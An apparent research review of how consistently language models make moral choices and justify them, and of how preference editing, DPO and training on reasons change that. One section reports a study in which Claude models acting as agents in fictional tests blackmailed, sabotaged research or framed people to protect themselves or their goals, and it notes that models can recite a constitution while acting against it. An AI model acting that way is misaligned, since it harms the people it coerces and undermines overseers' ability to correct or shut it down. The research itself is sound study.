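Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 variants more coherent, and the smallest scored higher with it than the largest did without it. But it made little difference to two of the other models and lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's score. Larger variants weren't always more coherent, since Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning.

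When GPT-5.4 compared two tiers of the same ladder directly with reasoning off, it picked the better one 99.0% of the time, so the failures don't seem to come from confusion about which tier is better. Yet more than half of its curves in that setting contained a reversal. It could prefer the improved treatment to the original and the original to some third outcome, but prefer the third outcome to the improved treatment.

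A curve fails strict monotonicity if the win rate slips from 10 out of 20 to 9 out of 20, but it passes if the model makes the same choice at every tier. A flat curve can be reasonable, because sometimes even the best tier is worse than the alternative, but it provides no evidence that the model responds to the improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the most monotone curves but the fewest with a statistically reliable trend, at 58%. Reasoning also made reliable trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 variants, so some of reasoning's apparent benefit may come from flatter curves.

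Ajayi and colleagues also report large differences between subjects. With reasoning on, 89% of curves about life and species were monotone, compared with 39% of those about personal freedom. They suggest that models reproduce the moral disagreements in their training data. This is plausible, but life and species has only four ladders, personal freedom has three, and religion, another weak subject, has one.

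### How incoherent choices limit any principle

A principle can't fit every choice a model makes if those choices contradict one another. Suppose Ruth's pain gets worse over seven versions of the clinic dilemma, and nothing else changes. The model picks Omar in the first three versions, Ruth in the fourth, Omar in the fifth, and Ruth in the last two. If greater pain gives Ruth a stronger claim, the right choice can switch from Omar to Ruth only once, so the principle fits at most six of the seven choices, or 86%.

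The model will still write a justification for the fifth choice. If it cites need, the principle doesn't support the choice, and if it cites something else, its reasons converge less. In general, the share of justifications that correctly use a rule to support a choice can't exceed the share of choices the rule fits. An exception for the fifth version would improve the fit, but the only change from the fourth is that Ruth is in more pain, which is hardly a reason to treat her less favourably.

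The ladder results don't give this limit directly. A curve can fail because the win rate falls from 18 to 17 out of 20, even though the model nearly always makes the same choice. Many of the reversals seem small. Ajayi and colleagues fitted the closest monotone curve to each set of seven win rates, and these curves explained 93% of the variation on average. A single principle could therefore fit most of a model's choices even if many of its curves fail the strict test. Researchers who test an edited model should calculate the limit from its own choices before they attribute scattered reasons to the edit.

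### Evidence of stable preferences

The main evidence on the other side comes from *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025), which uses a test that economists apply to shoppers. If a shopper buys apples when she could have afforded pears, she reveals that she likes the apples at least as much. If she later buys the pears when the apples would have cost less, she contradicts herself. A set of choices satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) when it contains no such contradiction, either directly or through a chain of choices. A single utility function can then explain all the choices.

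Seror turned moral questions into a similar budget problem. Models rated five statements from 0 to 5, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, or to use personal data without consent for the benefit of society. The model answered freely in one round, then had to pick one of 100 complete sets of ratings in each of 160 more rounds. Every set met a budget-like constraint, so moving one rating further left less room to move the others. In each round, moving the rating of one of the five statements used twice as much of the budget as moving any other rating by the same amount.

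He then measured how far the budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. A score of 1 means the choices are fully consistent. To interpret lower scores, he generated 1,000 sets of random choices from the same options for each model. A model passed at the 5% level if no more than 5% of the random sets scored as high as it did.

Of the 39 models tested in October 2024, seven passed at the 5% level, two of those also at the 1% level. Every major developer in the sample had at least one model that passed. If all the models had chosen at random, about two would have passed at the 5% level, so chance alone is unlikely to explain seven. But the test couldn't distinguish the other 32 from random choice at that level. Several models always picked "Option 1", and at least one model's response described its selection as random.

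The test may understate how consistent the models were, because each model could choose only from the 100 options it was shown, which might not include the answers it would have preferred. Seror therefore treats the scores as lower bounds. They are low even for the seven successful models, the weakest of which scored 0.333.

It is also unclear whether the consistency reflects a moral principle. Seror estimated the seven models' ideal answers from their choices, and all lay between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the midpoint of 2.5. A model that always chose the most moderate set of answers would score well on this test without any view about honesty or privacy. One of the seven, the very small Llama 3.2 1B, strongly disagreed with all five statements in the free round, but its later choices implied ideal answers near the middle. Seror warns that the consistency may come from imitating moral language.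 Since his prompt told the models not to explain their choices, the study provides no evidence about their reasons.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the measures?

The results on choices conflict less than they appear to, because Seror compared models with random choice, while Ajayi and colleagues compared them with perfect order. Seven different win rates in random order would rise steadily only once in 5,040 times. A quarter of the curves for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning did so. Ties make a steady rise more likely than one in 5,040, but even this model, the least coherent of the GPT-5.4 variants, would probably have beaten chance comfortably. None of Seror's models satisfied GARP completely, so all of them would have failed the stricter standard of perfect order.

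The same distinction helps to reconcile the ladder results with those of Mazeika and colleagues, whose fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on new pairs. Many pairs in a long, varied list contain outcomes of very different value, so a model can order those correctly and still misorder neighbouring tiers. A predictive test by Ajayi and colleagues supports this explanation. They fitted a statistical model to 80% of the tier comparisons and used it to predict the rest. Given one trial where the language model had picked the ladder outcome and one where it hadn't, the prediction was higher for the first about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the tier labels were shuffled. The choices clearly follow the tiers, even though they often break the exact order.

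None of these studies measured how often a single model cites one rule across dilemmas where different rules favour different options. Samway and colleagues group rationales into two broad schools, so a model that always cites the same rationale could look the same as one that uses eight. The low correlations between short and long answers are the clearest sign of instability, but they come from small models and a noisy ranking. This evidence does not establish whether unedited models have stable principles.

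Comparing an edited model with the original therefore requires the same format in both tests. Samway and colleagues' score changed by 0.178 without any training because the models explained their choices after making them instead of before. A researcher who changed the order of choice and explanation, turned on reasoning or asked for longer answers between the two tests could mistake the resulting change for an effect of the edit.

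## What happens to the reasons a model cites when its preferences are retrained?

Nobody seems to have published a full test of the reasons a model gives after its preferences are edited, so the evidence is partial. Samway and colleagues counted the kinds of reasons models gave before and after preference training, and another group tracked the values expressed in a model's answers. Most other researchers trained models towards a chosen preference and recorded only what the models picked.

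### A shift in the average reason

Samway and colleagues compared four open models before and after DPO, using weights the developers had published from both stages. The developers had first trained the models on example answers, then applied DPO as general training, not as an edit aimed at moral dilemmas. Each model answered the self-driving-car dilemmas three times, and an LLM judge labelled its reasons using the researchers' list of 16 rationales. A higher score again means a larger share of consequentialist reasons, and the last two columns of the table are derived from the scores.

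| Model | Score before DPO | Score after DPO | Consequentialist share | Effective number of schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.26 | 0.15 | 63% to 58% | 1.93 to 1.98 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.04 | −0.10 | 52% to 45% | 2.00 to 1.99 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.07 | −0.12 | 47% to 44% | 2.00 to 1.99 |
| Instella 3B | 0.26 | 0.33 | 63% to 67% | 1.93 to 1.89 |

The three larger models moved towards deontological reasons, and the smallest moved towards consequentialist ones. Samway and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may reinforce rule-based considerations in larger models, but four models are too few to establish this. If each were equally likely to shift in either direction, at least three of the four would shift the same way 62.5% of the time. The shifts are also small, averaging about −0.06, which is a third the size of the difference that Samway and colleagues found between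 reasons given before and after a decision.

No model came close to citing only one school of ethics. The effective number of schools can't exceed 2, and it was at least 1.89 for every model before and after DPO. OLMo 2 32B moved towards an even split.

Even a large shift in this score couldn't show convergence, because the score compares only the totals for two broad schools. Suppose a model gives 160 justifications with one reason each, and training moves its score from 0.10 to −0.10. Before training it gives 88 consequentialist and 72 deontological reasons, spread evenly over four rationales of each kind, so the effective number of rationales is about 8. After training the totals are reversed, which could happen in very different ways:

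| After training | Consequentialist reasons | Deontological reasons | Score | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converged | One rationale, 72 times | One rationale, 88 times | −0.10 | 2.0 |
| Scattered | Eight rationales, 9 times each | Eight rationales, 11 times each | −0.10 | 15.9 |

Training made the first model's reasons far more uniform and the second model's twice as varied, but both have the same score. A model can also converge on one reason without any change in its score. If it used to cite equality, the law and the needs of the vulnerable, and now cites only the needs of the vulnerable, its score stays the same because all three reasons are deontological.

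DPO also made all four models save the larger group more often. Tülu 3 70B's score for this rose from 0.80 to 0.88, and Instella 3B's rose from 0.50 to 0.62. The three larger models therefore saved more people while appealing less to outcomes. Their stated reasons may have become less consistent with their choices, but there are less worrying explanations. Equal treatment, for example, is a deontological reason that can also favour the larger group. The score also covers only dilemmas with groups of different sizes, so the additional deontological reasons may have come from dilemmas with groups of equal size. Counts of each rationale before and after DPO would help to settle this.

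### Values that move together

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 study from the MATS research programme, followed Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through several stages of training. The model's developers have released its training data and the weights from each stage. The researchers gave each version 43,960 queries that each implicitly asked it to choose between two values from a list of 265. Using sample answers by Claude 4 Opus as a guide, an LLM judge rated from 0 to 6 how strongly the answer favoured each value, and the value with the higher rating won the comparison.

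The researchers then ranked the values with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each value a score s so that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

A value that scores 1 higher than another should therefore beat it about 73% of the time.

The rankings changed most during supervised fine-tuning on instructions and during DPO, less during an earlier round of fine-tuning on reasoning, and least during the final stage of reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning had little effect because it rewarded only verifiable answers and included no further training on preferences. Fine-tuning on instructions raised safety-related values, such as sensitivity to trauma and suitability for the user's age. DPO lowered these again and raised others, such as luxury and goal orientation.

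Much of the movement could come from a single habit of refusing requests, rather than from the model adopting a principle of caution and then partly abandoning it. For some values, including intellectual property rights, the sample answers that express the value most strongly are consistently refusals. The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of its strongest sample answers that refuse the request, and compared these scores with the value rankings of 12 leading models. Many of the correlations were strong, positive for Claude models and negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The researchers conclude that a general tendency to refuse, or not to refuse, could explain many of the rankings.

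If training only makes a model refuse more often, a researcher might still conclude that it has learned to put protection from harm first. Say the model declines to reproduce a chapter of a novel, to give a teenager dating advice and to describe an assault. The judge credits it with respect for intellectual property, attention to the user's age and sensitivity to trauma, so all three values rise together. But the same model might also refuse to tell a parent how to recognise signs of abuse, even though a principle of protecting children would favour a detailed answer. Researchers can distinguish the principle from a habit of refusing only in cases like this, where the two lead to different answers.

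To reduce the effect of refusals, the researchers made a second test with less risky queries and no refusals among the sample answers. Changes in values still correlated with the original refusal scores, but less strongly. Refusals in the answers therefore can't explain the whole pattern, and the researchers suggest that the values also share some broader tendency related to safety. The test can't show whether this tendency is a principle or merely a cautious style, because the researchers scored the values expressed in answers and never asked the model to justify a choice.

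The study also found that training data can be a poor guide to what a model learns. The researchers trained Olmo with DPO on a harmlessness dataset in which the preferred answer in each pair was the safer one, but the model became less safe. They attribute this to even the preferred answers being much less safe than what the model would have written by itself. A developer who rewards choices that favour Ruth therefore can't assume that the model has learned to put the worse-off person first, even if every training pair fits that rule.

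### Edits that recorded only choices

Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, come closest to the full test. They had GPT-4o write 12,000 dilemmas, each setting two of three values (honesty, justice and autonomy) against each other, and a Gemini model proposed corrections to 4,055 of them. For each pair of values, they trained small Llama models, with 1 or 3 billion parameters, on 3,200 dilemmas that always favoured the same value.

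Before training, the models usually picked the first option. Afterwards, they picked the favoured value in at least 98% of new dilemmas from the same source and at least 90% of dilemmas that people had written. A model that had learned a rule such as "honesty comes before justice" would be expected to make the same choices. But Agarwal and Choudhury trained and tested the models on single-letter answers, so they collected no reasons. They acknowledge that their test doesn't measure the quality of explanations.

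A model could also do well with a simpler rule. In one example, a teenager knows that a younger sibling is lying about homework. The story includes a sentence saying that the teenager thinks honesty is crucial but also wants to be fair, and the options are to tell the parents or keep the secret. A model could learn to match an option to the statement about honesty, or to prefer telling over keeping quiet. The human-written dilemmas are a useful check, but there are only 20 for each pair of values, so one mistake changes the result by five percentage points.

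Agarwal and Choudhury tried to isolate the preference inside the model. They subtracted the original weights from the trained ones, which gave a vector Δ of everything that training had changed. Reversing this change should have reversed the preference, but it produced garbage, apparently because training had also taught the model to answer in the right format. To estimate that part, they averaged the changes from two models with opposite preferences, so that the preferences roughly cancelled out. They called the result Δ_instr and removed its direction from Δ:

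$$\Delta_{\text{pref}}=\Delta-\frac{\Delta\cdot\Delta_{\text{instr}}}{\lVert\Delta_{\text{instr}}\rVert^2}\,\Delta_{\text{instr}}$$

Subtracting a multiple of Δ_pref from the original weights and adding back some of Δ_instr produced a model with the opposite preference. For two of the three pairs of values, the larger models kept at least 98% of the accuracy that ordinary training achieves. Agarwal and Choudhury take this as evidence that a model can represent an abstract value separately from the wording of its training examples. The reversal shows that the preference is largely separable from the answer format, but it doesn't establish that the model represents honesty itself, because a direction for "tell rather than keep quiet" would also reverse.

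They also tried to combine "honesty over justice" with "justice over autonomy" to get a model that puts honesty over autonomy. Its choices were close to random, and the directions for different pairs were more than 80 degrees apart. Each direction came from a separate training run that involved only two values, so no run covered where the third belonged. That may be why the directions didn't fit together as parts of one general ranking might.

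When a model is fine-tuned on human decisions, there is no known rule that it should have learned. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers fine-tuned four open models on a small set of human decisions about kidney allocation. The models came closer to weighing patients' drinking habits and number of dependents as people do, but failed to learn people's more nuanced preferences. Many of their answers also became indecisive, which none had been before. A model that weighs drinking and dependents as people do might follow a principle about need or responsibility, or it might have learned a separate adjustment for each feature.

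Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Survey-to-Behavior*, trained models on survey ratings instead of dilemmas. They wrote 594 statements that express 20 human values, and had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters rate how important each statement was, from 1 to 6. They then trained a separate copy of each model for each value, lowering the ratings for that value and leaving the others unchanged. They also trained a control copy on the model's original ratings.

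The edits carried over to statements that the models hadn't seen, without changing other values much. Ratings for the target value fell by about two points on average, while ratings for other values moved by 0.12 to 0.21. The edits had less effect on moral judgments. When the models judged people's behaviour in Reddit posts, their verdicts moved in the expected direction by an average of 11.4% for Qwen3 8B, 2.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.9% for Falcon3 7B. This measure counts any probability that moves between verdicts twice, once as a fall and once as a rise, so Qwen's 11.4% corresponds to a shift of roughly six percentage points.

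The effect on verdicts differed between values, and the similarity between the statements and the Reddit posts seems to explain some of the difference. Statements about dependability described keeping promises and supporting friends, and many of the posts with that label were about the same things. All three models' verdicts moved in the expected direction. Statements about interpersonal conformity were mostly about politeness, such as saying please and thank you, but the posts with that label were often about boundaries in difficult relationships. Qwen rated this value 1.25 points lower after training, yet its verdicts moved 7.2% in the wrong direction. It seems to have learned something narrower than interpersonal conformity. Similarity doesn't explain every failure, though. Nie and colleagues considered the personal security statements highly relevant to the posts, and Falcon's ratings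 for that value fell by more than two points, but its verdicts moved the wrong way.

Training on several values at once could have larger effects. Nie and colleagues tested this in 134 text-based games that record harmful and power-seeking actions. In Qwen, a set of ratings intended to discourage power-seeking reduced it by about 20% and harm to other characters by about 47%, but Falcon barely changed. As in the other tests, the researchers recorded what the models did but not why. In one survey prompt, they told the models to give a single number and no motivation.

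### Training with the principle spelled out

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, started from explicit principles. They created a "rational" and a "moral" version of GPT-4o, using a game in which one player cooperates or defects and the other sees this before responding. If both cooperate, each earns more than if both defect, but either player earns the most by defecting while the other cooperates. Each version learned from 400 examples whose correct answers maximise

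$$u(x)=(1-\kappa)\,E[\pi\mid x,\hat y]+\kappa\,E[\pi\mid x,x]$$

π is the player's own payoff, x is its strategy and ŷ is the strategy it expects from the other player. The second term is what the player would earn if the other player used the same strategy, which reflects Kant's idea that one should act as one would want everyone to act. The rational agent has κ = 0 and considers only its own expected payoff. The moral agent has κ = 0.5 and gives both terms equal weight. Every training example included the calculation and a short explanation as well as the answer, so training covered the reasons for each choice too.

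Training changed the agents' choices. When the other player had cooperated, the original GPT-4o cooperated in return 98% of the time, the moral agent did so 89% of the time, and the rational agent never did. The rational agent was also supposed to maximise its payoff when moving first, but it always cooperated, even where its stated beliefs implied that it should defect. In one game, it put the chance of the other player cooperating at 50% if the agent itself cooperated and 47% if it defected. Given those estimates and the game's payoffs, cooperating would earn 27.5 points on average and defecting about 50.

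Lu and colleagues suggest that the training data caused this, because they had included many games in which cooperating was the best first move. The agent may have learned that move as a habit instead of working out its payoff each time. The test format may also have contributed. The training examples showed the calculation step by step, but the test limited replies to 20 characters, which left no room for a calculation or a reason.

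The agents then gave verdicts and ratings, without explanations, on dilemmas about self-driving cars. Both said every time that a car should swerve and kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians. They differed in how willing they were to buy a car that saves the most lives. On a scale from 0 to 100, the rational agent's average willingness was 87.5 when it imagined riding with a coworker and 20 with a family member. The moral agent's averages were about 67 and 66. Lu and colleagues interpret this as self-interest in the rational agent and a consistent Kantian rule in the moral one.

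Neither interpretation is secure. The original GPT-4o gave average ratings of 71 and 66, so it was already nearly as consistent as the moral agent. The rational agent's average rating was 20, but the standard deviation is the largest possible for that average, so it must have answered 100 in a fifth of the sessions and 0 in the rest. In the family scenario, it answered 0 every time when asked about a car that always protects its passengers, although an agent that put its family's safety first should have wanted that car. Its reasons might have shown what it was responding to, or at least whether it gave the same reason when it answered 100 as when it answered 0.

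Lu and colleagues did collect reasons in another test, where two agents repeatedly set prices for competing products and explained their strategy each time. Prices were higher when the prompt stressed long-run profit than when it encouraged undercutting, and this difference was smaller when two moral agents competed than when two rational agents or two copies of the original GPT-4o did. They report that the rational agents explicitly recognised their competitor's strategy and tended to avoid aggressive price cuts under the long-run profit prompt. But they describe such patterns in general terms and don't report how often the agents cited a given rule, so it isn't clear whether the reasons converged for either type of agent.

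## Can a model state the rule it was trained to follow, and does training on reasons help?

A model that learns a rule only from examples of choices might still be able to state it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Interpretability* by training OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices that followed precise numerical rules. They then asked the models to describe the rules, which never appeared in the training data.

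### A rule made of five numbers

The researchers created 100 imagined agents with names such as Macbeth and Thor. Each agent made one kind of decision, so Macbeth always chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes. Each agent had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, which made Macbeth as likely to prefer small condos as large ones. The agent picked whichever option had the higher total:

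$$U(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,\frac{x_i-\min_i}{\max_i-\min_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on attribute i and $x_i$ is the option's value on it. The fraction puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. With invented weights and condos, one choice might look like this:

| Attribute and range | Weight | Condo A | Condo B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area (500–2,000 sq ft) | 90 | 1,400 | 800 | 54 | 18 |
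| Ceiling height (8–12 ft) | 50 | 9 | 11 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Natural light (0–10 hours a day) | 40 | 4 | 7 | 16 | 28 |
| Walkability (0–100) | −70 | 90 | 40 | −63 | −28 |
| Age of building (0–100 years) | −30 | 20 | 60 | −6 | −18 |
| Total | | | | 13.5 | 37.5 |

Macbeth picks B because he dislikes walkable neighbourhoods, even though A is larger and floor area has the largest weight. If walkability had zero weight, he would pick A by 76.5 to 65.5. The models trained on 50 such choices per agent, 5,000 in total, and saw only the options and the pick.

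### How accurately the models reported their weights

To check what the models had learned, the researchers first gave them 50 new choices per agent and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind their answers. The estimated weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

Next, they gave the models ten more decisions per agent and had them report how heavily they weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, without stating a choice. Every report came from a separate conversation, so the models could not work out the weights by looking back at their choices. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the weights the models used.

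| Model giving the reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row rules out common sense as the main explanation, because an untrained model that guessed what most people want in a condo did little or no better than chance.

A correlation of 0.54 is still far from exact, since the reported weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights in use. If both were normally distributed around zero, the reported direction of a preference would be right about 68% of the time, so a model would often claim to like something it had learned to avoid. At a correlation of 0.75, the direction would be right about 77% of the time. Some of the error may come from estimating the five weights in use from only 50 choices.

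For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half the agents, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The training also helped with 100 new agents for whom the models had learned no preferences and had to rely on their own assumptions, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, the researchers put the best result in studies of people at about 0.80.

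### What these reports can't show about convergence

The experiment shows that a model trained only on choices can describe the rule behind them, at least roughly. So a developer who used one-letter answers to train a model to favour the worse-off person could reasonably ask it for its rule. The imagined characters don't seem to be essential, since a later summary of *Self-Interpretability* reports similar results when the researchers instructed the models how to make their own choices.

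But each rule applied to only one kind of decision. Macbeth's weights for condos don't apply to Thor's choice of refrigerators, so the experiment has no equivalent of a model that cites need in medicine, housing and schooling alike. The prompt also named the five attributes and asked for a number for each, so a model could not cite anything else or give an item-specific reason. Plunkett and colleagues point out that they tested what models can report, not what models mention unprompted.

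The researchers also averaged each agent's ten reports, which hides how much the reports varied. A model that gives natural light a weight of 40 every time has the same average as one that gives it 90 in half the reports and −10 in the rest. The second model might be raising the weight whenever it favours the brighter condo, which would be an opportunistic shift. The data are public, so someone could measure the spread.

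The weighted sum also shows how one fixed rule can produce different reasons. A model that followed Macbeth's weights could truthfully say it chose condo B for the quieter location, the high ceilings and the light. If two condos differed only in size, it would have to mention size. An LLM judge would count these as different reasons even though the weights hadn't changed. Much as in Ross's theory, every consideration counts each time, but a different one can be decisive. A test of an edited model should therefore ask for the general rule as well as the reason for each choice.

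### Choices can change before reports do

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models from the Qwen3 family and tracked them through training. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, made accurate choices long before it gave accurate reports. At checkpoint 1000, an early saved copy, the weights implied by the model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By checkpoint 3000 the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, even though training never included reports.

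A developer who stops training once the model's choices look right could end up with a model that follows a rule closely but describes it badly. Anyone testing the preference edit could not then conclude from the model's muddled reports that it lacked the rule.

The result at checkpoint 3000 is probably better than a typical edit would achieve, because Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best average score for choices and reports together. Smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned the choices well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with those choices. The researchers can't explain why.

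Before training, all but the smallest model described their choices better than chance. The researchers suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports. Training on random preferences then changed the choices, and only the 32-billion-parameter model began to recover its original accuracy in describing them. An edit can therefore make a model's reports about its own choices less accurate.

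Where training changes the model seems to partly explain whether its reports are accurate. Atkinson and colleagues removed, a few layers at a time, what training had added, and found that the copy with accurate reports depended on changes five or six layers earlier than the other copy did. They then trained only the early layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. Its reports had been inaccurate after training on all 40 layers, but were markedly better after training on only the first 10, 15 or 20. The researchers suggest that a model can describe a preference only if the preference is stored early enough for its existing verbal abilities to use.

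The delay may not be general. A 31-billion-parameter model in Google's Gemma family learned to report accurately without a delay, though it showed the same dependence on early layers.

### An accurate report may not depend on the choice

A model's report could be accurate without coming from the process that makes the choice. The summary of *Self-Interpretability* calls one alternative "cached self-knowledge". Training might teach a model to give light a large weight in its choices and, separately, to store the fact that it does so. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) describe the general problem that an intervention can lead a model to report an internal state correctly without the report depending on that state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the same doubt about the original experiment.

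The distinction matters when a later edit changes the model's choices. Suppose a model has stored the sentence "I put the worse-off person first" and further training then shifts its choices towards the greatest benefit. If the stored sentence survives, the model will keep citing need, so its justifications will agree on a principle it no longer follows.

Atkinson and colleagues looked for direct evidence that reports and choices share a cause. They trained 32 pairs of small add-ons to the model's weights. Both add-ons in a pair learned the same character's preferences and produced good choices, but only one produced accurate reports. They then estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. The contributions to the two tasks had an average similarity of 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. When the researchers switched on only the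 parts that mattered most for one task, models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to reproduce a given share of the effect on the other task.

This is good evidence that accurate reports can rely on the same internal mechanisms as the choices. However, the two groups' scores overlap, so the method can't show whether this is true of a single model. A rule of five numbers is also much simpler than a moral principle.

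Training a model to explain itself may also help its explanations stay accurate as its behaviour changes. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain which features of an input had influenced their answers, using example explanations that described earlier versions of the models or similar models from other families. The trained models' explanations often fitted their own current behaviour better than the behaviour in the examples. When other training changed their behaviour at the same time, their explanations changed too. This worked as long as the examples stayed sufficiently correlated with the model's current behaviour. An edit that reverses a preference might well break that condition.

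### Adding reasons to the training data

Developers can also put reasons into the training data from the start. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. The model acted as an autonomous agent and could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, usually to protect itself or its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests on average.

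The researchers first generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted the temptation. This had surprisingly little effect. They then generated new answers with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to be open about uncertainty, and deleted the instructions before training. The new answers discussed the ethics of the situation more often, and training on them worked much better.

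| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Correct actions | about 30 million | 15% |
| Correct actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Correct actions with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

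"Reasoning" here means the explanation the model shows the user. The researchers turned off the separate thinking that some models do before they answer.

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only advises. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to disrupt without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, explains who should take part in the decision and lists what they would need to know. Training on the advice set matched the test results of the 85-million-token set with a small fraction of the data, even though the advice set looked much less like the tests. It also led to better results on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour.

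In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to think and behave, and rewrote the response to fit. Without this step, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. The rate rose only to 2% when an earlier step that improved the users' questions was left out, a difference within the margin of error.

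Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their results suggest this, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. The data meant to show only correct actions also contained some reasons. In one sample, the assistant refuses to sabotage a rival system and explains that doing so would compromise its integrity. The final rewrite could also have changed the advice itself, its tone or its level of detail.

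The study measured what the models did, not whether their explanations converged. One answer from a model trained on the advice data shows why the two can differ. The model refuses to blackmail a man over his affair to stop him from shutting it down. It objects that blackmail would violate his privacy, manipulate him through threats, put its own survival above integrity and set a bad precedent. A judge could count four principles or one, depending on how they group these objections. Anthropic wanted the refusal, but nobody counted how often each objection recurred in other dilemmas.

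This account also comes from the developer, which uses these methods in its products. The researchers acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that other companies might get different results.

### The same choices with a different principle

The clearest evidence that reasons can affect what a model learns from its choices comes from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which used two copies of a small Llama model. Each copy was first trained on documents that explained preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. In one copy's documents, the reason was that good things should be affordable, and in the other's, it was a liking for American culture. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations that expressed these preferences.

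The copies then diverged on subjects that the cheese data didn't cover. The first preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies given the documents but not the cheese training showed the same values less strongly. The experiment illustrates a problem with any edit that uses only choices, which is that the training data may fit several principles equally well. Li and colleagues measured the models' preferences but did not collect justifications, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would cite affordability or America.

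The same method reduced harmful actions in tests like Anthropic's. The rate fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B when training combined documents about a set of principles with conversations that followed them. Neither part alone reduced the rate as much. With conversations alone, even when they included written reasoning, the rates were 48% and 14%. With much more conversation data, however, training on conversations alone matched the combined method in Qwen3-32B.

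Training on documents that contain reasons doesn't always change a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared three copies of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. The first was trained on 230,000 documents that show AI systems acting well and give their reasons for avoiding the alternative. The second was trained on documents about AI systems that act badly, and the third on neither set. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

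The three copies ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but the differences mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. The first two copies performed similarly on all but two of the chat tests, and on one of those the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

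These results don't directly contradict those of Li and colleagues, because OpenAI used fictional scenarios instead of documents about the model's own principles. It also deliberately left out safety training, so the model never practised acting on what it had read. OpenAI's results do show that reading about good reasons isn't enough to make a model act on them.

### Reciting a principle without acting on it

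Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, written in the style of blog posts, podcast transcripts and other ordinary texts. They combined these with stories about well-behaved AI systems, which together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They also identify a related risk, that a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it and so recite it perfectly while acting against it. In a test of justifications, this would look like the fixed-phrase pattern, but with a more sophisticated phrase.

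To check for this, the researchers compared many experimental models. Those that recalled the constitution better also tended to answer open-ended questions better and do better on the blackmail test. The researchers conclude that the models were "somewhat internalizing the content". That is a fair description, but the evidence is indirect, because the models were trained on different amounts of material, and more training could improve recall and behaviour separately. A correlation across models doesn't establish that any one model acts on the principle it can state. Establishing that would require something closer to the belief-depth tests that challenge a model on what it has learned.

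Other findings from the same work suggest that a model can recite its constitution without internalising it. Reinforcement learning improved recall of the constitution but not the open-ended scores, and the researchers don't know why. The models also gave different answers when asked "what do you think" and "what does Claude think". This gap remained after training on high-quality answers and appeared even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. The researchers take it as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the Claude character.

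The principle a model cites could therefore depend on how a researcher words the question. The edited model might recite that the worse-off person comes first when asked which rule it follows in allocation dilemmas, but write something else when asked why it has just picked Omar. Convergence should be measured using the second answer, because only that answer justifies a choice.

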